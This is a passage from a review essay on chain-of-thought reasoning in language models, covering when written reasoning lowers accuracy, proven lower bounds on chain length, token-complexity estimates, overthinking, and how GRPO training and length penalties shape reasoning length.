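Differences in format may have contributed to this reversal. Oddly, the 7B model scored 12 points higher than the 32B model when writing code directly. Kurtulush argues that length can't explain the reversal because both models had the same 256-token cap, but the cap affects a model more if it writes longer functions or adds comments. The scoring program ran the longest marked block of Python and, if it found none, treated the whole output as code. A correct function could therefore fail if the model added an explanation and didn't mark the code. Kurtulush treats the 7B model's loss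 as real but unexplained.

A stricter test would use only questions with single-token answers, end the prompt just before the answer, and record the next token. Reasoning models may need extra checks, because some keep reasoning even when told to answer directly, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

### Why a benchmark has no complexity class

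Kurtulush also labelled MMLU and ARC as TC0, and GSM8K and MATH as P-complete, meaning among the hardest problems in P. These labels apply to problems whose inputs can grow without limit, but a benchmark is a fixed list of questions, so a shallow circuit could store all the answers.

Treating each benchmark as a sample from a larger problem doesn't justify the labels. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Each step is in TC0, and so is any fixed number of them in a row. GSM8K would fall outside TC0 only if its problems could grow without limit in a way that had no shortcut. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including mathematics, so some of its questions need several calculations and others need only one fact.

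Kurtulush tested a more detailed set of labels by having the model Gemma 2 27B classify individual questions by the kind of computation they needed. Its classifications matched Kurtulush's labels for 96% of GSM8K questions but only 59% for MMLU, 4.3% for HumanEval and 1.5% for ARC. Overall agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, far below the study's target of 0.7. Kurtulush had labelled ARC as a form of parity, while Gemma classified most of its questions as factual recall. Counting the dependent steps in each question is safer than giving a whole benchmark one label.

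### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they put their thinking into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) tested language models on six such tasks, and a chain of thought consistently made performance worse on three.

A chain of thought can make models worse at some tasks. In one, the models saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. A chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4% and Claude 3 Opus's from 70.7% to 62.7%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's barely changed. In the second task, the models had to pick out a face they had seen from similar ones, and all six models tested did worse with a chain of thought. In the third, they learned labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions, and a chain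 of thought increased the number of rounds they needed by up to 331%.

The psychological explanation is that language describes some patterns badly. A written description of a face leaves out the details that distinguish it from similar ones, and a written rule captures the general pattern better than the exceptions. In the letter task, a model can use attention to compare the new string with all 15 examples at once, but if it writes down a rule, it may follow the rule instead. Results on the other three tasks were mixed. For example, people reason poorly about logical contradictions when asked to explain them, but models generally improved with a chain of thought, perhaps because their training data includes a lot of formal logic.

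More recent models still sometimes do worse with reasoning on:

- **Character-level tasks.** *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on a test involving palindromes, while Gemma 4 31B did equally well in either mode on four tasks it had nearly mastered. The paper suggests that long reasoning introduces variation in format without adding useful information.
- **Questions about beliefs and intentions.** In *PerSo* (2026), reasoning improved three Qwen3.5 models' answers about people's emotions in conversations but lowered their scores on beliefs by 1.5 to 2.5 points. The 35B model's score on intentions fell from 73.75% to 66.5%. The paper's explanation is that people state beliefs more openly than emotions, so there is less to work out.
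- **Trick questions.** *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped when a model had to look past the literal meaning of a request, but sometimes led it to abandon a correct first answer about everyday physics.
- **Tasks with tools.** *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, when it could have run code. In another case, the model decided that a document was out of reach without searching for it.

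The tool failures come from choosing the wrong action, so they don't tell us how much computation the task needed.

Evidence conflicts on whether reasoning helps with theory-of-mind tasks, which test whether a model can work out what someone believes. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more failures. Harder questions could explain both, but limiting the reasoning also reduced failures. Models often started from the answer options and looked for reasons to choose one, and they did better when made to reason before matching an option. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) concluded that reasoning makes models more robust on these tasks, based partly on a comparison of Claude with reasoning on and off.

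Some reports that reasoning hurts performance come from errors in scoring or comparison. An early draft of Kurtulush's study reported large losses on MMLU and ARC because the scoring program took the first capital letter from A to D in each response as the answer. In a chain that discussed all the options, that letter was usually A, whatever the final answer. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) retracted a claim that reasoning makes models worse at emotional support. The claim came from comparing different models, but switching reasoning on and off within the same models showed no effect.

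Comparing different models can also exaggerate the benefits of reasoning. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), reasoning models solved 19% of a set of Japanese riddles, while other models solved 9%. But accuracy also rose with release date, and reasoning models tend to be newer.

### Depth, retrieval and easier choices

A chain of thought can help a model by adding serial depth, making its knowledge easier to retrieve, or replacing one hard choice with several easier ones.

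In a study of retrieval, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence once helped less, so switching to reasoning mode doesn't explain the whole gain. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens let the model exceed the depth limit of one pass. But the repeated text was fixed in advance, like filler dots, so the gain is better explained as extra parallel computation.

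The model's real reasoning helped more than filler, especially over many attempts, so the content mattered too. The researchers listed the facts in that reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning turned off. The facts helped considerably more than filler of similar length. For example, the model could not correctly name the tenth king of Nepal on its own, but it could after seeing the first nine. The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list and account for some of the gain.

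Retrieval of this kind works less well when the recalled facts are wrong. On the first set of questions, 41% of answers were correct when every fact in the preceding reasoning was true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Harder questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, but comparing different attempts at the same question still showed a gap, though a smaller one.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, explain the third benefit mathematically. They treat answering as a choice among N possible answers and derive an upper bound on the error that grows as

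N^(2/d)

where d is roughly the number of independent directions in which inputs can vary. If a chain divides the choice into n steps, with m₁ to mₙ options that multiply to N, the bound grows as

m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d)

Suppose d is 4 and there are 10,000 possible answers. Choosing directly gives 100, while a chain of four choices, each among ten options, gives a total of about 12.6, so the chain should help. With only four possible answers, choosing directly gives 2 and a chain of two choices, each between two options, gives a total of about 2.8, so the chain should hurt. This could explain why reasoning sometimes harms performance on simple questions with few possible answers.

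The prediction depends heavily on d. If d were 20, the direct choice among 10,000 answers would give 2.5 and the four steps 5.0, so the same chain would hurt. The comparison also treats upper bounds as actual errors. Nadgir and colleagues found support for their theory in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. They also found that Qwen3-32B predicted each token in a written GSM8K solution with much more certainty than an immediate answer. The other two explanations also predict this, because recalled facts and finished calculations both make the next token easier to predict.

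### An experiment to tell them apart

An experiment can separate these benefits by varying one task demand at a time and measuring how much a chain of thought helps. Every condition without a chain should include filler tokens of the same length, so that extra parallel computation can't explain the difference.

| Change to the test | If the chain adds depth | If it helps retrieval | If it splits up a choice |
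|---|---|---|---|
| More dependent steps, with every fact in the prompt and the same possible answers | gain grows | no change | little change |
| Less familiar facts, still one lookup | no change | gain grows | no change |
| More possible answers, same number of steps | no change | no change | gain grows |
| Relevant facts in place of the chain, without intermediate results | gain disappears | most of the gain remains | gain mostly disappears |

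Tracking shuffled objects comes close to the first test, because the number of possible answers stays the same as the list of instructions gets longer. GSM8K doesn't, because longer problems may also have larger numbers and more complicated wording. Gekhman and colleagues ran a version of the last test for factual recall, and their results support retrieval as the explanation.

Filler isn't always a neutral control, however. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene, and found that replacing part of their reasoning with filler changed more decisions than cutting that part. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, so the content of the reasoning had some effect. Measuring the loss from removing the reasoning would have overstated that effect, because much of the change came from disrupting the format.

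A written calculation usually provides both extra depth and easier choices, so these two benefits are the hardest to separate. One test is to train the same architecture on many more direct answers. If it learns to answer without a chain, one pass already had enough depth, as in Prystawski and colleagues' artificial worlds. If it still fails, researchers can add layers or run the existing ones more times, then retrain it on the same direct answers. An improvement that varies with the number of dependent steps would suggest that the model lacked depth.

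## How long the written chain needs to be

When a task needs written steps, the model has to write down at least the results it can't carry forward any other way. Most chains are far longer than this minimum. Theorists have proved minimum lengths for a few well-defined problems, and researchers have estimated them for ordinary questions by making models write less.

### Proven lower bounds

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves how fast the chain must grow as the input gets longer for four problems. The proofs are for a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over many.

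| Problem | Chain must grow at least as fast as | Their best chain grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Multiplying two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Whether a path connects two points in a graph with V points and E connections | E log V | E log V |

The school method of multiplication needs about N² steps, so a model that copies it writes far more than necessary for long numbers.

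Amiri and colleagues prove that a chain computing parity must grow in proportion to the input, because a much shorter chain would have to ignore some of the bits. They first fix some of the input bits so that each hidden state depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Fixing a few more bits for each written token then determines the whole chain, and with it the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, many bits are still free at this point. But flipping any one of them would change the parity, so the answer can't already be determined.

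The whole input can influence which position an attention head reads, so some problems need no chain. For example, a single head can check whether every bit is 1 by looking for a 0. Amiri and colleagues prove that for any problem a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input, the simplified transformer either needs no chain or needs one that grows in proportion to the input's length.

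Real attention can average over many positions, which makes counting easier. The small transformers trained by He, Fan and colleagues usually learned parity without a written chain, so the bound doesn't apply directly to ordinary models. It is still unknown whether a more realistic transformer could learn to solve these problems with much shorter chains.

The bounds also cover only the worst case and ignore constant factors. In Amiri and colleagues' experiments, transformers still solved parity when the chain contained only about every third running result. On the median task, they sometimes failed when the chain left out every second number. In He, Fan and colleagues' experiments, models tracking shuffled objects failed unless they wrote every result. The proofs therefore show how the chain's length grows, but the number of tokens per step depends on the task and the training.

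### The fewest tokens per question

Nobody has proven a minimum chain length for ordinary questions, but researchers can estimate one by asking models for shorter and shorter answers. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) gave five models 1,500 mathematics questions with 31 different prompts. Some prompts limited the number of words or steps, and others asked for bullet points, Chinese or text without spaces.

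On a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, GPT-4o scored 42% when told to give only the final answer. It scored 81% when told to think step by step, using 586 tokens on average, and 79% with 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar. Across the 31 prompts tested, accuracy depended much more on the length of the chain than on its style.

Lee and colleagues propose that each question has a token complexity τ for a given model, meaning that the model answers correctly if and only if its response has at least τ tokens. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right with nearly every prompt that produced more than about 53 tokens and wrong with nearly every prompt that produced fewer. The table compares the average lengths of actual responses with the estimated minimum needed to solve every question the model could solve.

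| Model | GSM8K: step by step | GSM8K: "be concise" | GSM8K: minimum | MATH-500: step by step | MATH-500: "be concise" | MATH-500: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 266 | 190 | 24 | 635 | 505 | 172 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 | 136 | 18 | 373 | 283 | 105 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 212 | 169 | 42 | 373 | 287 | 143 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 195 | 148 | 27 | 549 | 475 | 93 |

The minimums are probably too low, because Lee and colleagues average over all questions and count the ones the model never solved as needing no tokens. Reaching the minimum would also require knowing each question's threshold in advance.

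A length threshold correctly classified 90% to 97% of the responses, but the researchers tested each threshold on the same 31 responses they had used to choose it, which makes the result weaker evidence that length matters. Also, if a model answers a question correctly with every prompt, or with none, a threshold fits perfectly whether or not length matters.

### Why a chain can be too long

Under the threshold model, a longer response is never less accurate than a shorter one. That may be roughly true for responses of a few hundred tokens, but reasoning models write thousands, and several studies find that their accuracy eventually falls as responses get longer.

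Nadgir and colleagues describe an explanation by Wu and colleagues (2025), in which a model has to balance the difficulty of each step against the errors that accumulate over many steps. A simple formula with invented numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose a problem takes T operations and the chain divides them equally among n steps. Each step fails with probability

s + c(T/n)²

where s is the chance of a slip in any written step, such as miscopying a number, and c measures how quickly a step gets harder as the model packs more operations into it. The whole chain is right with probability

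(1 − s − c(T/n)²)ⁿ

which is highest at about n = T√(c/s). Take a problem with 24 operations and a 1% chance of a slip in each step. For the weaker model c is 0.25%, and for the stronger one it is 0.0625%.

| Steps | Operations per step | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 57% | 86% |
| 6 | 4 | 74% | 89% |
| 12 | 2 | 78% | 86% |
| 24 | 1 | 74% | 77% |

The weaker model does best with 12 steps and the stronger one with six. A problem with twice as many operations would need twice as many steps in each case. But a stronger model doesn't always do best with a shorter chain. If it also made slips a quarter as often, its best number of steps would go back up to 12.

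Nadgir and colleagues' own theory, which treats a chain as a series of smaller choices, leads to a similar conclusion. It also adds up the chance of error at every step, but it doesn't need a separate chance of a slip. For N possible answers and inputs that vary in d independent directions, their bound on the total error is lowest when each choice has e^(d/2) options. This makes the best number of steps

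n* = (2/d) × ln N

With 10,000 possible answers and d = 4, the best chain has about 4.6 steps with 7.4 options each. The bound is then proportional to 12.5. Splitting the same choice into 20 steps raises this figure to about 25, because each step adds some risk of error but barely narrows down the answer.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that more capable models capture more of the relevant directions, so their d is higher and their best chain is shorter. With d = 8, the example needs only 2.3 steps. However, the full bound also contains the factor D^(−1/d), where D is the amount of training data. This factor grows with d, so the formula alone doesn't explain why the more capable model should be more accurate.

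### Measuring the best length

Nadgir and colleagues tested for a best chain length by using different prompts to vary how much Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote. Errors were usually lowest at an intermediate length, but the researchers say this doesn't prove a best length exists. They divided the competition problems into four groups, choosing the cutoffs that gave the clearest pattern, and the group with the longest chains still had no clear best length.

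In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models by reinforcement learning, using length penalties of different strengths to produce many versions of each model with different average reasoning lengths. In many cases, accuracy on mathematics and code rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, a version of Qwen3-4B that averaged about 6,600 tokens solved 24.7% of the problems, while the version without a length penalty averaged over 12,000 tokens and solved 19.5%.

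This is better evidence than a comparison of naturally long and short answers, because the researchers controlled the length penalty. One exception to the pattern is Qwen3-1.7B, which did at least as well without a penalty as with one. Training cut answers off at about 16,000 tokens. If the tests used a similar limit, some of the longest attempts may have failed only because they were cut off.

Nohara and colleagues also took several answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. It was right more often as chains got longer, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. For example, a model with short chains might solve one problem in 95% of attempts and another in 30%, giving the same wrong answer in most of its other attempts at the second. Its average accuracy is then 62.5%, and its most common answer is right only on the first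 problem. With longer chains, it might solve the problems in 70% and 45% of attempts, with its wrong answers scattered. Its average accuracy falls to 57.5%, but its most common answer is now right on both problems.

An intermediate length is therefore better for someone who takes a single answer, but longer chains may help someone who can run many attempts and choose the most common answer.

Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, studied the length that reasoning chains converge to during reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, this length rose steadily from GSM8K through the five difficulty levels of MATH. Within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, more capable models converged to shorter chains. Five reinforcement learning algorithms led to similar lengths for the same model and task.

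These trends agree with both theories, but Gan and colleagues treat the length a model settles on as the best one. Nohara and colleagues' Qwen3-4B is a counterexample, because without a penalty it wrote about twice as much as its most accurate version. Gan and colleagues argue that a short chain strays from the right solution, while a long one becomes too sensitive to incidental details of the question. Their explanation relies on an analogy between writing a chain and training a model, and some of its central quantities can't be measured.

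### Long chains and wrong answers

Much of the evidence that models overthink, or reason for longer than is useful, comes from comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) sorted each model's 450 answers to MATH-500 problems by length and divided them into ten equal groups. The table shows the share of correct answers in six of the groups.

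| Model | Shortest tenth | Third | Fifth | Seventh | Ninth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 93% | 84% | 84% | 62% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84% | 91% | 87% | 73% | 51% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 84% | 80% | 80% | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 93% | 89% | 76% | 71% | 69% | 84% |

Accuracy collapsed in the longest answers from the two DeepSeek models but not in those from the two Qwen models. Zhai and colleagues conclude that an unusually long chain is a sign that a DeepSeek model is having difficulty, whereas the Qwen models write long chains even when they are doing well.

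The table doesn't show that length causes errors, because the groups mix easy and hard questions. Harder questions tend to produce longer chains and more mistakes. The limit of 8,192 tokens may also have cut off some of the longest answers.

The paper's data are also inconsistent. The paper gives an average of 8,898 words for the longest Qwen3 answers, but that many words can't fit within 8,192 tokens. The ten groups for the distilled model average 71% accuracy, but the paper's count of correct answers implies 58%.

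Comparing several attempts at the same question controls for its difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the shortest attempt was more accurate than a randomly chosen one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks, while the longest was less accurate by 5.4 to 18.8 points. The comparison left out unfinished chains, so the token limit can't explain the difference. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) also found that wrong answers were significantly longer than right ones.

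Even this comparison doesn't show that the extra text did harm. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a question. In 60 of them, it reaches the right answer in 2,000 tokens. In the other 40, it makes a mistake, detects a problem and continues to 6,000 tokens. It then gets the right answer in 10 of these. The short chains are always right, while the long ones are right a quarter of the time. But stopping every attempt at 2,000 tokens would lower overall accuracy from 70% to 60%.

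Researchers have to change the length of the reasoning to find out whether length itself is harmful. Nohara and colleagues changed it through training, and they cite work by Ghosal and colleagues in which making an already trained model reason for longer could lower its accuracy. Choosing the shortest of several attempts can be useful whether or not length causes the errors, because it only requires short attempts to be right more often.

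### Which questions depend on length

*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that an answer's length mattered on questions a model solved some of the time, but made little difference on easier or harder ones. The study sampled many answers to each question from three Qwen3 models and compared each answer's length with the lengths of the correct answers to the same question. On questions the models solved in 25% to 75% of attempts, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and lower for shorter or longer answers.

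Part of this result follows from how the researchers grouped the questions. If a model solves a question in 95% of attempts, accuracy can't rise much at any length, and if it never solves one, accuracy can't fall. The finding is still useful because it shows on which questions adjusting the length is most likely to change the answer.

Models also stop early on some of the questions that are hardest for them. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, sampled ten answers per question from several reasoning models. Answers got longer as questions got harder, up to a point, but a model's answers to questions it never solved were much shorter than its answers to questions it solved about a fifth of the time. Xia and colleagues call this overconfidence. Gan and colleagues' finding that length rises with difficulty may therefore hold only for questions the model can sometimes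 solve.

### How much of a finished chain the model needs

Zhai and colleagues measured how early a model could have stopped. They took chains that had led to a correct answer, cut them off after the first step, then after the second, and so on, and made the model answer each time. The redundancy of a chain is

1 − k/N

where N is its number of steps and k is the first point at which the forced answer is right. A chain of 40 steps that already gives the right answer after the tenth has a redundancy of 75%.

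Average redundancy was between 61% and 93% for all four models on GSM8K and MATH-500. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the chains. The necessary part grew quickly with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 19 on the hardest. It also wrote more in total on the harder problems, so its redundancy fell only from about 72% to 59%.

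These figures probably overstate how much a model could safely leave out. A chain with 60 steps gives the model 60 chances to answer correctly, and a lucky early guess counts even if the model would have answered differently after the next step. When Zhai and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer from the partial chains instead, redundancy was between 31% and 60%.

The measure also covers only chains that ended in a correct answer. It counts checking a correct result as redundant, but the model can't identify in advance which results need checking. Routine checking could therefore be worthwhile even if most checks change nothing.

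### How training makes answers longer

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does little to limit the length of a model's written reasoning. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified setting in which a problem requires K successful moves and each attempt at a move succeeds with probability p. If K = 3 and p = 0.5, six attempts are enough 66% of the time, 12 are enough 98% of the time, and 20 are enough 99.98% of the time. Another attempt always raises the chance of success slightly, so no finite number is best. With a penalty of 0.01 per attempt, it would be best to stop after 12.

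The theorem depends on the language model being unable to detect which moves have succeeded. If it could, it would stop after the third success, which takes six attempts on average, and would always earn the reward. This simplified setup can explain long chains but not falling accuracy, because extra steps in it never make a correct answer wrong.

The training formula can also favour length more directly. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method, has the model write a group of answers to each question. It gives each answer an advantage:

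advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. The original version of GRPO, given in full by He, Zhou and colleagues, averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token's weight is the advantage divided by the answer's length.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Dividing the advantage by the answer's length gives each token a weight of −0.00058 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, but only −0.000058 in one of 10,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a short wrong answer much more strongly than each token of a long one. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. On questions that a model mostly gets wrong, this can make its answers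 longer without making them more accurate.

Removing the division doesn't solve the whole problem. Nohara and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B model with a version of the formula that weights every token in the group equally, and it still averaged over 12,000 tokens.

Length penalties can have unexpected effects too. He, Zhou and colleagues trained models with the reward

r = y − L/L_max

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the answer's length and L_max is the maximum length. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, they differ only in length. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns even small differences in length into a strong training signal. This should teach the model to give up quickly on questions it can't solve.

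The length penalty made Qwen3-4B's answers shorter at first, but they grew longer again later in training, mainly because wrong answers got longer. He, Zhou and colleagues suspect that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. Rewarding length instead produced longer answers, but late in training the extra text was often repetitive.

They then tried choosing separately for each question whether to reward shorter or longer answers. Their method compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of the sampled answers, then rewards whichever length was more accurate. This improved accuracy by up to 4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO on a 2026 mathematics competition. For Qwen3-4B, it also cut average length by as much as 37% from what it was before this training.

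Xia and colleagues instead reward longer answers on hard questions and shorter ones on easy questions. They report 12% shorter answers and 1.85% higher accuracy than with GRPO. For questions the model never solves, they encourage longer attempts, while He, Zhou and colleagues' method applies no length reward because neither half is more accurate.

### Why token counts are a poor measure of reasoning

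Reasoning models write far more than the models Lee and colleagues tested, but the amount varies widely even on the same questions. In Zhai and colleagues' data for MATH-500, answers averaged about 1,100 words for DeepSeek-R1 and 2,900 for Qwen3-30B Thinking, though the Qwen model was not clearly more accurate. Amiri and colleagues cite a case of OpenAI's o3 using millions of tokens on a single task. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's frontier models may use very different amounts.

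Some of the variation in length is just wording. GPT-4o kept nearly all of its accuracy when it ignored grammar and wrote a third as many tokens. The minimum length also depends on how much reasoning a model can do between tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 97% and 95% on GSM8K when thinking step by step, but Sonnet's estimated minimum was 18 tokens and Haiku's was 42. Sonnet may have done more of its reasoning in its hidden states, so its shorter chain doesn't mean it reasoned less.

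Looped models make token counts even harder to compare, because two chains of the same length can involve very different amounts of serial computation.

A better measure would count only the written results that later steps depend on. Zhai and colleagues partly did this by deleting one step at a time and checking whether the answer changed. But if a chain states the same result twice, deleting either copy may leave the answer unchanged, so this test can miss steps that matter. Testing how steps depend on one another would require changing every copy of a result and checking whether later calculations change too.
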